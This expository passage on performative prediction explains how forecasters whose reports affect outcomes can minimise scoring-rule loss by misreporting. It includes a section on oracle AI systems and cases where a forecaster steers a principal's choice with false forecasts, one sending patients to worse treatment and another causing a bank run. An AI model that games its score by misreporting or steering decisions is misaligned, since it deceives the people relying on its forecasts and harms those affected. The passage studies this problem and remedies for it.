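The left side is the amount by which the forecaster understates the event's probability. When α is positive, the right side is positive for reports below one half, so the forecaster understates the probability. For reports above one half, the right side is negative and the forecaster overstates it. Influence therefore pushes the report away from one half, and the gap between the report and the true probability is proportional to both the influence and the report's distance from one half. In the example, the gap is 25.5% minus 15%, or 10.5 points, which equals 0.3 times the 35 points between 15% and one half.

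Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, solved the linear case in full, with an additional penalty for misreporting that an audit might uncover. Without the penalty, and for an influence below one half, an event with fixed point p* has the best report

p = p* − α(1 − 2p*)/(2 − 4α)

or 0% or 100% if the formula gives a number outside that range. Here is what happens to the 30% event as influence grows:

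| Influence | Best report | True probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 0.210 |
| 0.2 | 23.3% | 28.7% | 0.207 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 25.5% | 0.201 |
| 0.375 | 0% | 18.75% | 0.188 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 12% | 0.120 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 3% | 0.030 |

When the influence α exceeds one half, the report with the lowest expected loss is always 0 or 1. The expected loss is a parabola in the report p, and the coefficient of p² is 1 − 2α. This coefficient is positive when α is below one half, which puts the minimum somewhere in the middle, but negative when α is above one half, which puts the minimum at one of the ends. With an influence of 0.6, a forecaster who reports that the event is impossible lowers its probability to 12% and has an expected loss of 0.12. An honest report would have an expected loss of 0.21. This difference is large enough that someone could detect it by trial with only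 about 70 forecasts of each kind.

The less likely an event is, the less influence it takes to make 0% the best report. The 30% event requires an influence of 0.375, while an event with a fixed point of 10% requires one sixth. A forecaster of rare disasters may therefore score best by reporting a 0% chance, even if the forecasts have only a modest effect on whether the disasters happen.

The error rises and then falls as influence grows. It is 18.75 points at an influence of 0.375 but only 3 points at 0.9, because a very influential forecaster can predict 0% and make that nearly correct. A principal who checked only whether the forecasts matched the outcomes would be most suspicious of forecasters with moderate influence.

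When a higher forecast makes the event less likely, as with the hospital readmission, α is negative and the scoring rule pushes the report towards one half. With the same fixed point of 30% and an influence of −0.3, the best report is 33.75%, which lowers the true probability to 28.9%. The forecaster exaggerates the risk because doing so makes the event less likely.

Chan also studies a nonlinear case, in which confident forecasts make the outcome less certain. For instance, voters who hear that their candidate is sure to win may stay at home. In Chan's formula, an event that would otherwise have a 30% chance has a fixed point at about 32%. The score-maximising report is about 35%, which also leaves the true probability at about 32%. Chan calls a report honest if it gives the probability before the forecast has any effect, which is 30% here. The two standards of honesty agree in the linear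 example but differ in this one, so a principal would have to decide which number she wants.

### Why no strictly proper rule is immune

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper rule fails for some f, so replacing the Brier loss with another such rule would not remove the problem. For any strictly proper rule and any probability strictly between 0% and 100%, there is an f for which that probability is the only fixed point, yet the forecaster expects a better score from a different report. This is true even if the influence must be below 1 throughout, so that the outcome's probability always changes by less than the forecast does.

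Their proof starts from an extreme case in which the event's true probability always equals the forecast. Every report is then honest, so the forecaster can choose the one with the best expected score. That report is never strictly between 0% and 100%. For example, if a forecaster keeps reporting 30% while the true probability q changes, the expected Brier loss is 0.09 + 0.4q, which falls as the event becomes less likely. Reporting each new q honestly lowers the loss further, because the rule is strictly proper. The same reasoning works for any strictly proper rule. The expected score of a fixed report is always a straight line in q, so it doesn't get worse in at least one direction, and honest updating then improves on it.

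The second step is to weaken the influence slightly, so that the true probability starts at 30% and moves 99% of the way to the forecast. Now 30% is the only fixed point, but the scores have hardly changed, so the report that was better before is still better. Under the Brier loss, reporting 0% gives the event a 0.3% chance and the forecaster an expected loss of 0.003, compared with 0.21 for the honest report of 30%.

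This proof uses a world where the forecast has a very strong influence on the outcome. To show how common such cases are, Oesterheld and colleagues next consider an f drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves. They prove that, with probability 1, no report strictly between 0% and 100% is both honest and score-maximising.

For two outcomes, the reason follows from the balance between accuracy and influence. At a fixed point the pull towards accuracy is zero, because the report is correct. If the report is also the best one, the influence term must be zero too, so either the forecaster has no stake in the outcome at that point or f is flat there. Under a strictly proper rule, at most one report leaves the forecaster without a stake (50%, for the Brier loss). A randomly drawn curve has probability zero of crossing the diagonal at exactly that report, or of being exactly flat where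 it crosses.

"Almost never" depends on how one draws the curves, though. The theorem gives no weight to cases where the forecast has exactly no effect, such as an eclipse or tomorrow's rain, and honest reports are optimal in those cases. It also treats a forecaster who is off by ten points the same as one who is off by a hundredth of a point. And it leaves out reports of 0% and 100%, which can be both honest and optimal if the forecast is enough to determine the outcome.

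The direction of the misreport depends on the scoring rule, even among rules that are equivalent for a forecaster with no influence. Suppose the principal charges the Brier loss but also pays a bonus of 1 whenever the event happens, whatever the forecast. If the forecaster can't affect the event, the bonus doesn't change the best report, and the combined rule is still strictly proper. But with an influence of 0.3, the expected loss in the 30% example becomes 0.4p² − 0.42p, and the best report rises from 15% to 52.5%, above the resulting true probability of 36.75%.

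### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how far the best report can be from the truth. At the best report, the forecaster can't gain by moving closer to the true probability, so whatever accuracy would add, influence must take away. This gives

Error ≤ influence × stake / sharpness

where sharpness measures how quickly the rule's penalty steepens as the report moves away from the truth. Under the Brier loss the sharpness is 2 everywhere and the stake is at most 1, so the error is at most half the influence. With an influence of 0.3, it can't exceed 15 points.

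The log score has a larger stake at most reports, but it is also much sharper near 0% and 100%. The ratio of stake to sharpness peaks at about 0.22, for reports near 18% and 82%. The largest possible error is therefore less than half as large as under the Brier loss. For the 30% event, the two rules compare as follows:

| Influence | Rule | Best report | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Brier | 15% | 25.5% |
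| 0.3 | Log | 20.5% | 27.2% |
| 0.6 | Brier | 0% | 12% |
| 0.6 | Log | 6% | 16% |

The log score also prevents the forecaster from calling a possible event impossible, since that would risk an infinite loss. Someone who has to plan for a rare event will care more about this than about the size of the gap. A forecast of 6% for a 16% risk is too low by a factor of less than three, but a forecast of 0% gives no reason to prepare. Scoring rules can make the error for yes-or-no events as small as one likes, but the drawbacks of doing so make such rules impractical.

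The report's distance from the fixed point is also limited, provided the influence is below 1 everywhere. If the report is a distance D from the fixed point, the true probability is at most αD from that point, so the error is at least (1 − α)D. The distance can therefore be no larger than the largest possible error divided by 1 − α. In the example, the report is 15 points below the fixed point and the true probability is 4.5 points below it, which leaves an error of 10.5 points.

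As the influence approaches 1, this limit becomes useless, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that no better one exists. In their example, the true probability is 2.4% plus 0.97 times the forecast for forecasts up to 80%, and it stays at 80% for higher forecasts. The only honest report is 80%, the single fixed point, where the expected Brier loss is 0.16. A report of 0% minimizes the expected loss, at 0.024, because it leaves the event with a 2.4% chance. This report is 80 points from the honest one but only 2.4 points from the resulting probability. If the event were a patient's recovery, the forecaster would get a better accuracy score by lowering the chance of recovery from 80% to 2.4%.

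Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with the Brier score to see how large errors typically are. They measure error by the Euclidean distance between two forecasts, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps across outcomes. With two outcomes, a gap of ten percentage points appears twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", so the distance is about 0.14.

For yes-or-no events, they assumed that f was a straight line and tried every combination of influence (the line's slope, from 0 to 1) and fixed point. For influence up to 0.5, the largest error equaled the theoretical limit. With an influence of 0.3, for instance, the largest error is 15 points. It occurs when the fixed point is about 21%, where the highest-scoring report is 0% but the true probability is 15%. For stronger influence, the largest error is below the limit and shrinks as the influence approaches 1.

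They then turned to events with five possible outcomes. In each simulated world they drew five random probability distributions, one for each outcome that the forecaster could declare certain. A forecast that spreads its probability over several outcomes produces the corresponding mixture of these distributions. They generated 1,000 worlds and dropped 52 in which the computation took more than two minutes. In the other 948, the results were:

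| Distance of the best report | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the true probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| From the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

A distance of 0.100 corresponds to overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. A distance of 0.152 corresponds to errors of nearly eleven points in each direction.

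The theoretical limit was far too pessimistic here, exceeding the actual error by 0.40 on average. The size of the error correlated fairly weakly with the strength of the influence (0.31) and more strongly with how far the fixed point was from giving all five outcomes the same probability (0.41). This fits the idea that errors grow with the forecaster's stake in the outcome. A forecaster who gives every outcome a 20% chance gets the same score whatever happens, and so has no reason to prefer any of them.

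In these toy worlds, the response to the forecast is always linear, and the forecaster knows it perfectly. The influence is also very strong, averaging about 0.56 judging by the trend line that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted to their results. Most published forecasts probably have far less. So the 0.100 figure does not estimate how wrong real forecasters are. The formula does carry over, and it gives small errors for small influence. With an influence of 0.02, the Brier loss allows an error of at most one percentage point.

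### Would a perfect predictor make self-fulfilling prophecies?

Some researchers have proposed building "oracle" AI systems that only answer questions and make forecasts, hoping these would be safer than systems that pursue goals in the world. One worry is that a very capable oracle would make self-fulfilling prophecies. It would predict how people respond to its forecasts and choose one that comes true once they have responded.

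This is right if a perfect predictor is one whose forecasts are always correct, but usually wrong if it is one that gets the best possible score. In the 30% example, the only self-fulfilling forecast is 30%, but the score-maximiser reports 15%. The forecaster knows this report will move the true probability only part of the way to 15%, leaving it at 25.5%, so the report is neither honest nor self-fulfilling. Better knowledge of f wouldn't help, since the forecaster already knows f perfectly and uses it to choose 15%.

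A self-fulfilling forecast can even have the worst expected score of all. With an influence of 0.6 and a fixed point of 50%, a forecaster who reports 50% is right and has an expected loss of 0.25. Reporting 0% makes the true probability 20% and reporting 100% makes it 80%, and either report has an expected loss of only 0.20. Every other report has an expected loss between 0.20 and 0.25, so the only correct forecast has the highest. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecaster can pass every calibration test that uses the forecasts and the available facts about each case, and still have the largest expected squared loss of any forecaster.

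When the score-maximiser forecasts a 15% chance, the event happens 25.5% of the time, and a principal who kept a list of a hundred such forecasts would usually notice the discrepancy. Correcting the forecasts would be harder, because if she published 25.5% instead, the public would react to the new number and the true probability would rise to 28.65%. If a forecaster reports fixed points, the forecasts match the true probabilities and, as Perdomo points out, the outcomes look exactly as they would if the forecaster were very good and had no influence on them.

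The two kinds of predictor agree in some cases. If the forecaster has no influence, both report the true probability. If the event's probability always becomes whatever is forecast, every report is self-fulfilling, and a score-maximiser under the Brier loss picks 0% or 100% because either makes the outcome certain. Between those limits, they can also agree at isolated points, such as a fixed point of 50% when the influence is below one half. For most other events, a principal can have a forecaster who is right or one who gets the best score, but not both, and a strictly proper rule rewards the second.

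## Seeking accuracy by changing the world or by fitting it

"Be as accurate as you can" is an ambiguous instruction to a forecaster whose forecasts affect the outcome. It could mean choosing the report with the lowest expected loss, taking into account how each report would change the probability. In the 30% example with an influence of 0.3, that report is 15%. The instruction could also mean taking the probability as given and reporting the number that matches it. A forecaster who had reported 15% would then see that the probability is 25.5% and that the report should be revised, whereas a report of 30% needs no revision because the resulting probability is also 30%.

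Write L(p, q) for the expected loss of reporting p when the true probability is q. The two instructions are then

Changing the world: choose the p that makes L(p, f(p)) smallest.

Fitting the world: find a p that no other report beats while q stays at f(p).

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a report p passes the second test only if p = f(p), so the forecasts that fit the world are exactly the fixed points of f.

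### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Some philosophers hold that accuracy is the basic good of belief, and that people should follow the rules of rational belief because doing so serves accuracy. In 2013 Hilary Greaves challenged this programme with cases in which a belief affects whether it, or some other belief, is true. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, retell three of them:

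- **Promotion.** Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she seems to doubt her chances, and she can't act. If her degree of belief that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x.
- **Leap.** Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his degree of belief that he will make it is x, his chance of making it is x.
- **Imps.** Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her degree of belief that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with a chance of 1 − x/2.

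A belief of 50% matches Alice's chance of success and also gives her the lowest expected Brier loss, so it doesn't matter which way she reads the instruction. Bob's chance always equals his belief, so every belief fits the world, but he gets the best score only if he is certain of success or certain of failure.

Emily's case is the hardest. Suppose she sets her beliefs about the ten summerhouse children to match their true chances, and adds up the Brier losses on all eleven beliefs:

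| Belief in the child she sees | Chance for each of the ten | Loss on the first child | Loss on the ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.25 | 1.88 | 2.13 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.54 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which is lowest when x is zero. So Emily does best by being certain that the child in plain view isn't there. This makes her completely wrong about that child but completely right about the other ten. Greaves called this an "epistemic bribe" and described feeling torn about whether a rational person would take it.

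Emily's gain from the bribe depends on the number of children in the summerhouse and on the scoring rule. If she is honest, she is penalized 0.25 for each of those children. Denying that the first child is there removes these penalties but adds a penalty of 1, so it improves her score only if there are more than four children in the summerhouse. Under log loss, complete denial would give her an infinite loss, but she could still cut her total from 6.93 to about 4.16 by lowering her belief in the first child to about 6%. Konek and Levinstein note that for any measure of accuracy, someone could devise a case in which taking a bribe gives the best score.

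### Is it rational to take the bribe?

Konek and Levinstein think Emily would be irrational to take it, and that someone who values only accuracy can explain why. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective writes down butter when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the notes. Beliefs, like the detective's notes, are good to the extent that they match the world, whereas actions are good to the extent that they make the world match what someone wants.

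On this view, one should judge a state of belief by holding the world fixed and asking whether another state would match it better. Suppose Emily takes the bribe. All ten children are now certain to come out, and there is a child in front of her. She can therefore tell that she is in the wrong state, since someone who believed in all eleven would be more accurate. Moving to that state wouldn't help her, because each child's chance of coming out would drop to 50% and her expected loss would rise from 1 to 5. But Konek and Levinstein treat that as an effect of changing her mind, which has no bearing on how well her present beliefs fit the world.

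Konek and Levinstein's test permits exactly the fixed points, which are full belief in the child for Emily, 50% for Alice, and any belief for Bob. In one variation, Alice's boss is certain to promote her if her confidence is below 50% and certain not to otherwise. No belief passes the test in that case, just as no forecast was correct when officials imposed social distancing in response to any forecast above a threshold. Konek and Levinstein accept that Alice would be irrational whatever she believed, and blame the world for it.

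They also give a reason not to count the effects of adopting a belief. Building a particle collider or reading one's sister's diary could make one's beliefs more accurate, yet nobody thinks it a failure of rational belief to leave the diary shut. Adopting a belief for its effects is the same kind of act as opening the diary. Both may be sensible ways to get what one wants, but they are practical decisions.

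The obvious objection to Konek and Levinstein's test is that it sometimes requires people to hold beliefs they know will be less accurate than others they could have had. An honest Emily knows she is giving up 1.5 points. Konek and Levinstein answer by comparing this to choosing a birthday present. Someone could buy his partner socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. The socks would match her desires perfectly, probably better than a present chosen by paying attention to what she likes. Most people would still say that only paying attention to what she likes is a way of giving good presents.

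In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr agrees that beliefs should conform to the world, but thinks this means giving up the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy. Her main example resembles Bob's. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you can do it. Anyone who wants the most accurate belief should become certain of either success or failure. Carr finds this implausible. The teacher's information favors neither success nor failure, so 50% confidence should at least be allowed. It would also be odd for the same evidence to support complete confidence and complete disbelief but nothing in between. And you might have good evidence, perhaps from brain scans, that you tend to stay uncertain in such situations.

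Carr then examines the calculation philosophers have used to show that accuracy favours the ordinary rules of belief. If you start out 50% confident that you will succeed, the standard formula gives complete confidence an expected Brier loss of 0.5, because it averages over worlds where you succeed and worlds where you fail. Yet if you were completely confident, you would certainly succeed and your loss would be zero. So Carr argues that the formula can't be measuring the accuracy you would have if you adopted the belief, and that philosophers need to explain what it does measure and why that matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* makes the related point that the standard proofs score beliefs even in worlds where nobody could hold them.

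Konek and Levinstein's detective example supplies part of the missing explanation. Suppose a bystander watches you prepare for the handstand, and the bystander's opinion has no effect on you. If you are 50% confident, the bystander does best to say 50%, and would have an expected loss of 0.5 by being certain. The standard formula gives the score of such a bystander. This explains the number, but not why people who do influence events should judge their own beliefs as if they didn't. To explain that, Konek and Levinstein rely on the view that beliefs are like the detective's notes. Carr could accept this view without agreeing that rational belief aims at accuracy.

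Carr also reports an earlier reply from the philosopher James Joyce, which concerned a version of the handstand in which you succeed only if your confidence is 50% or less. The most accurate pair of beliefs is 50% for success and 0% for failure, with a total loss of 0.25, while the best pair that adds up to 100% loses 0.5. Michael Caie concluded from cases like this that it can be rational for beliefs to break the laws of probability. Joyce answered that adopting the incoherent pair, 50% and 0%, might be a good choice that leaves you in a bad state, just as one might advise someone to take a pill that earns a reward by making them act irrationally later.

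Carr replies that this doesn't work for the original handstand. There the choice with the best score leads to complete confidence that you will succeed, which is coherent and true. The only thing that could be wrong with it is that you jumped to 100% when your evidence supported 50%, but Joyce's approach would recommend that jump.

Separating choices from states therefore handles Emily's case well, since her final belief contradicts what she can see, but it does little about Bob's. If he talks himself into certainty because certainty scores best, his final belief still passes Konek and Levinstein's test, which checks whether a belief fits the world but not why the person holds it rather than another belief that would also have fit.

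Another of Carr's examples is a problem for the test. Suppose the chance is always 50 percentage points above or below your belief, unless you believe 79%, in which case the chance is 79%. Only a belief of 79% matches the resulting chance, but it seems strange to say that your evidence supports it. Carr raised this objection to a proposal to score beliefs by their distance from the true chance, and it applies equally to Konek and Levinstein. The objection would matter less to a principal who only wants a number she can rely on, since 79% would be right once the forecaster had reported it.

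*Counterfactualism Handout* opposes norms such as believing what is true, and defends its alternative against the objection that it permits bribes.

### Retraining until nothing changes

As Oesterheld and colleagues recount, Perdomo and co-authors drew a similar distinction for machine learning in 2020. They distinguished a performatively optimal choice, which maximises the score, from a performatively stable one, which is the best response to the outcomes it produces. A probability forecast is stable exactly when it fits the world.

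A learner can reach a stable forecast without knowing that it has any influence. Suppose the learner in the 30% example first publishes a forecast of 60%. This raises the true probability to 39%, and after many such events the data show that 39% of them happened. The principal retrains the learner on these data, and it now forecasts 39%. But with the lower forecast the true probability falls too, so the next batch of data calls for another correction:

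| Round | Published forecast | True probability | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 39% | 0.282 |
| 1 | 39% | 32.7% | 0.224 |
| 2 | 32.7% | 30.8% | 0.214 |
| 3 | 30.8% | 30.2% | 0.211 |

The distance from 30% shrinks to three tenths of its previous size in each round, because the influence is 0.3.

Each round treats the true probability as fixed because the outcomes are already in the data. When the learner switches from 60% to 39%, it is choosing the number that best fits events that followed a 60% forecast, and its new forecast can't change those events. The data contain no events that followed a 39% forecast, so the calculation doesn't reflect the effect of publishing one.

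This becomes clearer if the learner starts at 15%, the report with the best expected score. On the resulting data, a forecast of 25.5% would have lost 0.190 instead of 0.201, so the learner switches to it. Its loss then rises to 0.205, then to 0.208 in the next round, and eventually settles at 0.210. Each correction increases the loss on the new data, even though it would have reduced the loss on the old data. A learner that chose its forecasts for their effects would have stayed at 15%.

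Retraining doesn't always converge. In Alice's case the influence is −1, so a forecast of 60% produces a true probability of 40%, and a forecast of 40% produces one of 60%. A learner that fully refits each time will alternate between these forecasts for ever. If it instead moves only halfway from 60% towards 40%, it reaches 50% and stays there. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss both complete refitting and gradual adjustment, and either can lead to a fixed point under suitable conditions. Whether a real learner behaves like this depends on how the principal trains it.

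### Several honest forecasts

With an influence below 1 everywhere, there is only one fixed point, and retraining leaves no choice about where to end up. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a case with three. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

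The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts is correct if the newspaper publishes it. Between 10% and 60%, the probability of a run is slightly below the forecast, and between 60% and 90% it is slightly above. Retraining therefore moves the forecast away from 60%, downwards or upwards depending on where it began:

| Round | Starting at 50% | Starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
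| 1 | 47.6% | 71.8% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 26.3% | 82.4% |
| 11 | 10.7% | 88.6% |

A start at 59% would also end near 10%, and a start at 61% near 90%, though both would take longer. Near 60% the influence is about 1.2, so any small deviation grows by more than a fifth each round. The forecast of 60% is honest, but a learner would stay there only if it started at exactly 60% and its data had no chance variation.

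So the bank's future may depend on the first forecast the newspaper happened to publish, perhaps from a model trained on other banks. The learner does not aim to cause a run. It corrects its errors each time, and readers react to the corrections. Its final forecast of 90% is as well calibrated as a forecast of 10% would have been, but the depositors are much worse off.

A score-maximiser would choose differently. Suppose the principal somehow restricts it to honest forecasts, so it can report only one of the three fixed points. The expected Brier loss is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at either 10% or 90%, so the forecaster would avoid 60% and be indifferent between the other two. If the upper fixed point were 91% instead, the expected loss there would be 0.082, and the forecaster would prefer the near-certain run.

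Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, for a yes-or-no event with several fixed points, the one with the best expected score is always the highest or the lowest. Their impractical scoring rules can make the error as small as one likes, but they don't remove this preference. The forecaster would still have a reason to steer events towards one of these extremes, and could do so while reporting almost exactly the truth.

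A forecaster that isn't restricted to fixed points would announce that a run is certain. By the formula, that makes the probability of a run 94.6% and the expected loss 0.054, lower than at any fixed point. The best low forecast is about 3%, with a loss of 0.078. For this bank, a score-maximiser therefore causes a run. Retraining causes one only if the initial forecast is above 60%, which is an improvement but not enough for a principal who cares about the depositors.

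Oesterheld and colleagues suggest limiting the use of systems that report fixed points to cases with a single, desirable fixed point. To follow this advice, the principal needs to know a good deal about f, but in their model only the forecaster knows it. The principal might learn something by retraining from several starting points and checking whether they lead to the same fixed point, but with a bank, each attempt would risk a run.

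### Accurate forecasts that do harm

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, ask what is wrong with a prediction that makes itself true, apart from any bad outcome it happens to cause. They use a well-known experiment from 1968, in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave the children at an elementary school an intelligence test. They told the teachers that it could identify pupils who were about to make remarkable progress. In fact they had picked about a fifth of the children at random. Eight months later, those children had gained significantly more on the test than the others. (King and Mertens cite a later review that warns against overstating such effects.)

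The researchers had no evidence about these particular children, so their predictions contained no information. If the usual explanation is right, the predictions came true because the teachers believed them and treated the chosen pupils differently. Anyone who compared the predictions with the later scores would have concluded that the test worked. King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling predictions typically arise from a mistake about how a prediction relates to the thing it predicts, and that the mistake is easy to miss because the prediction turns out true. Neither people nor machines see an error that would prompt them to look for a fault, so nobody corrects the prediction, and it becomes hard to hold anyone accountable for the result.

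In medicine the same thing can happen to a model that starts out with real information. Take an invented hospital with two equally large groups of patients. With a gruelling treatment, 60% of the first group survive and 30% of the second. A model learns these figures from past records and forecasts them correctly. The doctors then decide to treat only patients whose forecast is above 40%. Without treatment, survival in the second group falls to 10%:

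| Stage | Forecast for second group | Survival | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the doctors use the model | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| After they start using it | 30% | 10% | 0.13 |
| After retraining | 10% | 10% | 0.09 |

A fifth of the patients in the second group now die when they would have lived, yet the model's score improves at both steps. The model also appears better at distinguishing who will survive, because the gap between the groups has grown from 30 points to 50. After retraining, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have no reason to withdraw it.

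The middle row shows a warning sign: the model predicts 30% survival, but only 10% survive. Retraining, the usual response to a drop in calibration, would remove this sign without reducing the harm. Lasting calibration doesn't prove that a model helps, either. If the original forecasts had stayed correct for both groups without retraining, survival in each group would have been the same as before, so using the model would have saved nobody overall.

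No one in this hospital wanted to make patients predictable, and the learner only fitted the records it received. The doctors made the kind of mistake King and Mertens describe. They thought 30% measured how ill these patients were, but it measured how they fared with treatment. The retrained model's 10% measures how they fare without it. A more honest forecaster wouldn't help, because as long as the doctors keep to their 40% threshold, 10% is the only correct forecast for the second group. A forecast above 40% would get these patients treated, but it would be false.

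## When forecasts decide which action is taken

The hospital asked for the chance that a patient survives, which depended on what the doctors did after reading the forecast. It could have asked for two numbers instead, the chance of survival with the gruelling treatment and the chance without it. For the second group of patients, the right answers are 30% and 10% whatever the doctors decide, and anyone who compares them will treat these patients.

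A conditional forecast is a forecast of what would happen if someone took a given action. Climate scientists make such forecasts when they predict temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution. A forecast usually affects an outcome by changing what people do, so fixing the action removes that influence.

Boeken and colleagues show that a correct forecast for each action always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action chosen, because the outcome then has a fixed probability under each action. If the forecast can also affect the outcome in another way, there is no such guarantee, because people might respond to any forecast in a way that makes it wrong. In the Covid example, no single forecast could be correct. Suppose the officials instead ask for the chance of an outbreak with social distancing and the chance without it. The correct answers are 0% and 100%.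 The officials choose distancing, and no outbreak follows, as forecast.

Boeken and colleagues admit that the condition may be hard to justify in practice. A patient who hears that a treatment rarely works might stop following the doctor's instructions, and the forecast would then affect survival even with the treatment fixed. The description of the action can also be too coarse. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines a diner who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant. A forecaster who predicts that the diner won't enjoy a restaurant can lead them to order something cheap there. Asking about each dish would prevent this, but it requires many more forecasts.

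### The forecast that nobody checks

The principal sees the outcome of only the action she takes, so she can score only the forecast for that action. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 why this matters. In a medical version of their example, a patient has a 50% chance of recovery with surgery and a 25% chance with medication. The principal picks the treatment with the higher forecast and penalizes the forecaster by the Brier loss on that forecast.

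An honest forecaster reports 50% for surgery and 25% for medication. The patient has surgery, and the expected loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for surgery and still reports 25% for medication, the patient gets medication and the expected loss falls to 0.1875. Under log loss, the same lie lowers the expected loss from 0.69 to 0.56.

The lie halves the patient's chance of recovery, and the principal can't discover it from her records. A quarter of the patients on medication recover, as forecast, and nobody has surgery, so she has no outcomes to check the 20% forecast for surgery against. When a forecaster said 15% for an event that then happened 25.5% of the time, a long enough list of forecasts would have revealed the error.

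The forecaster and the principal don't always disagree. Under the Brier loss, the forecaster prefers the action that leaves less irreducible uncertainty. If the better action has a chance a of success and the worse one a chance b, the forecaster prefers the worse one when a(1 − a) is greater than b(1 − b), which simplifies to

a + b < 1

The chances for surgery and medication add up to 75%, so the forecaster and the principal prefer different treatments. If the chances were 80% and 40%, both would prefer surgery. A principal therefore has most reason to worry about steering when her options are poor.

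Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the unit asks for a single forecast, the best-scoring answer is exactly 70%, which leads the unit to withhold the care and gives an expected Brier loss of 0.13. If the unit asks for conditional forecasts, the forecaster does best to report 90% without extra care and something higher with it. The expected loss falls to 0.09, but the patients are no better off because the unit still withholds the care. With honest conditional forecasts, the unit would give the care and most of these patients would survive, but the expected loss would be 0.16.

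Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can solve this problem for a single forecaster if the principal always takes the action that looks best. Boeken and colleagues proved a second impossibility result that allows the principal to respond to forecasts in any way. Suppose she prescribes medication if the surgery forecast is at most 40% and the medication forecast is at least 40%, and operates otherwise. Honest forecasts lead to surgery and an expected loss of 0.25. A forecaster who says 40% for both gets her to prescribe medication and expects a loss of 0.21, even though the medication forecast, which is the one she checks, is 15 points too high.

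Their proof uses one action whose outcome is hard to predict and another whose outcome is easy to predict. A slightly wrong forecast for the easy action can score better than a perfect forecast for the hard one. The forecaster therefore gains from giving that wrong forecast if the principal takes the easy action only when she hears it. One can construct such a principal for essentially any ordinary scoring rule. Dishonesty can still score better when the principal's choice is partly random. If she chooses at random a third of the time in the 40% example, the honest forecaster expects a loss of 0.24 and the dishonest one 0.22.

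Few real principals behave this perversely, and one who simply takes the action that looks best is easier to help. The known remedies require very different things of the principal, although *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats them as interchangeable. Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring only an estimate of the forecaster's error.

### Choosing at random

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues have the principal occasionally take an action that doesn't look best. She then divides the loss on that action's forecast by the probability of choosing it, a method known as inverse-probability weighting. If she takes an action one time in ten, the loss on its forecast counts ten times as much when she does. On average, the larger weight cancels the lower chance of being scored, so the forecaster's expected total loss is the sum of the losses on all the forecasts,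 as if the principal had taken every action. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by steering the principal's choice.

Here is the expected Brier loss in the surgery example, if the forecaster says 25% for medication either way:

| How the principal chooses and scores | Honest 50% for surgery | False 20% for surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the higher forecast | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| Takes it 90% of the time | 0.244 | 0.203 |
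| Takes it 90% of the time and weights the losses | 0.438 | 0.528 |

Randomising alone leaves the lie profitable. With weighting, the lie costs 0.09, the square of the 30-point error.

Chen and colleagues prove that every action must have some chance of being taken if forecasters are to strictly prefer reporting their own beliefs. If the principal never operates, for example, two forecasters who agree about medication but disagree about surgery expect the same score from any given report. No rule could then make each of them strictly prefer to report their own belief.

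To keep forecasts honest, the principal must sometimes take an action she has good reason to think is worse. If one patient in ten gets medication, the average chance of recovery falls from 50% to 47.5%. She can choose the worse action less often, but then she has to multiply its score by a larger number, and the most she might owe grows without limit as the action's probability approaches zero. Chen and colleagues show how to find the smallest probability that a budget allows. If the most she could owe for any action before weighting is $100 and she has $2,000, every action needs a probability of at least 5%. The best action can then have a probability of 95% if there are two actions, but only 55% if there are ten.

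She also has to keep her word. A doctor who has just learned that surgery doubles the chance of recovery will want to operate, even if the dice select another treatment. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to risk hiring the slower of two developers, which they call "not credible behavior". *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) states more generally that the decision rule that serves the principal best destroys the forecaster's incentive to be honest. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities of their choices, and that a learner needs an enormous amount of data if some actions are very rare.

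### Paying for good outcomes

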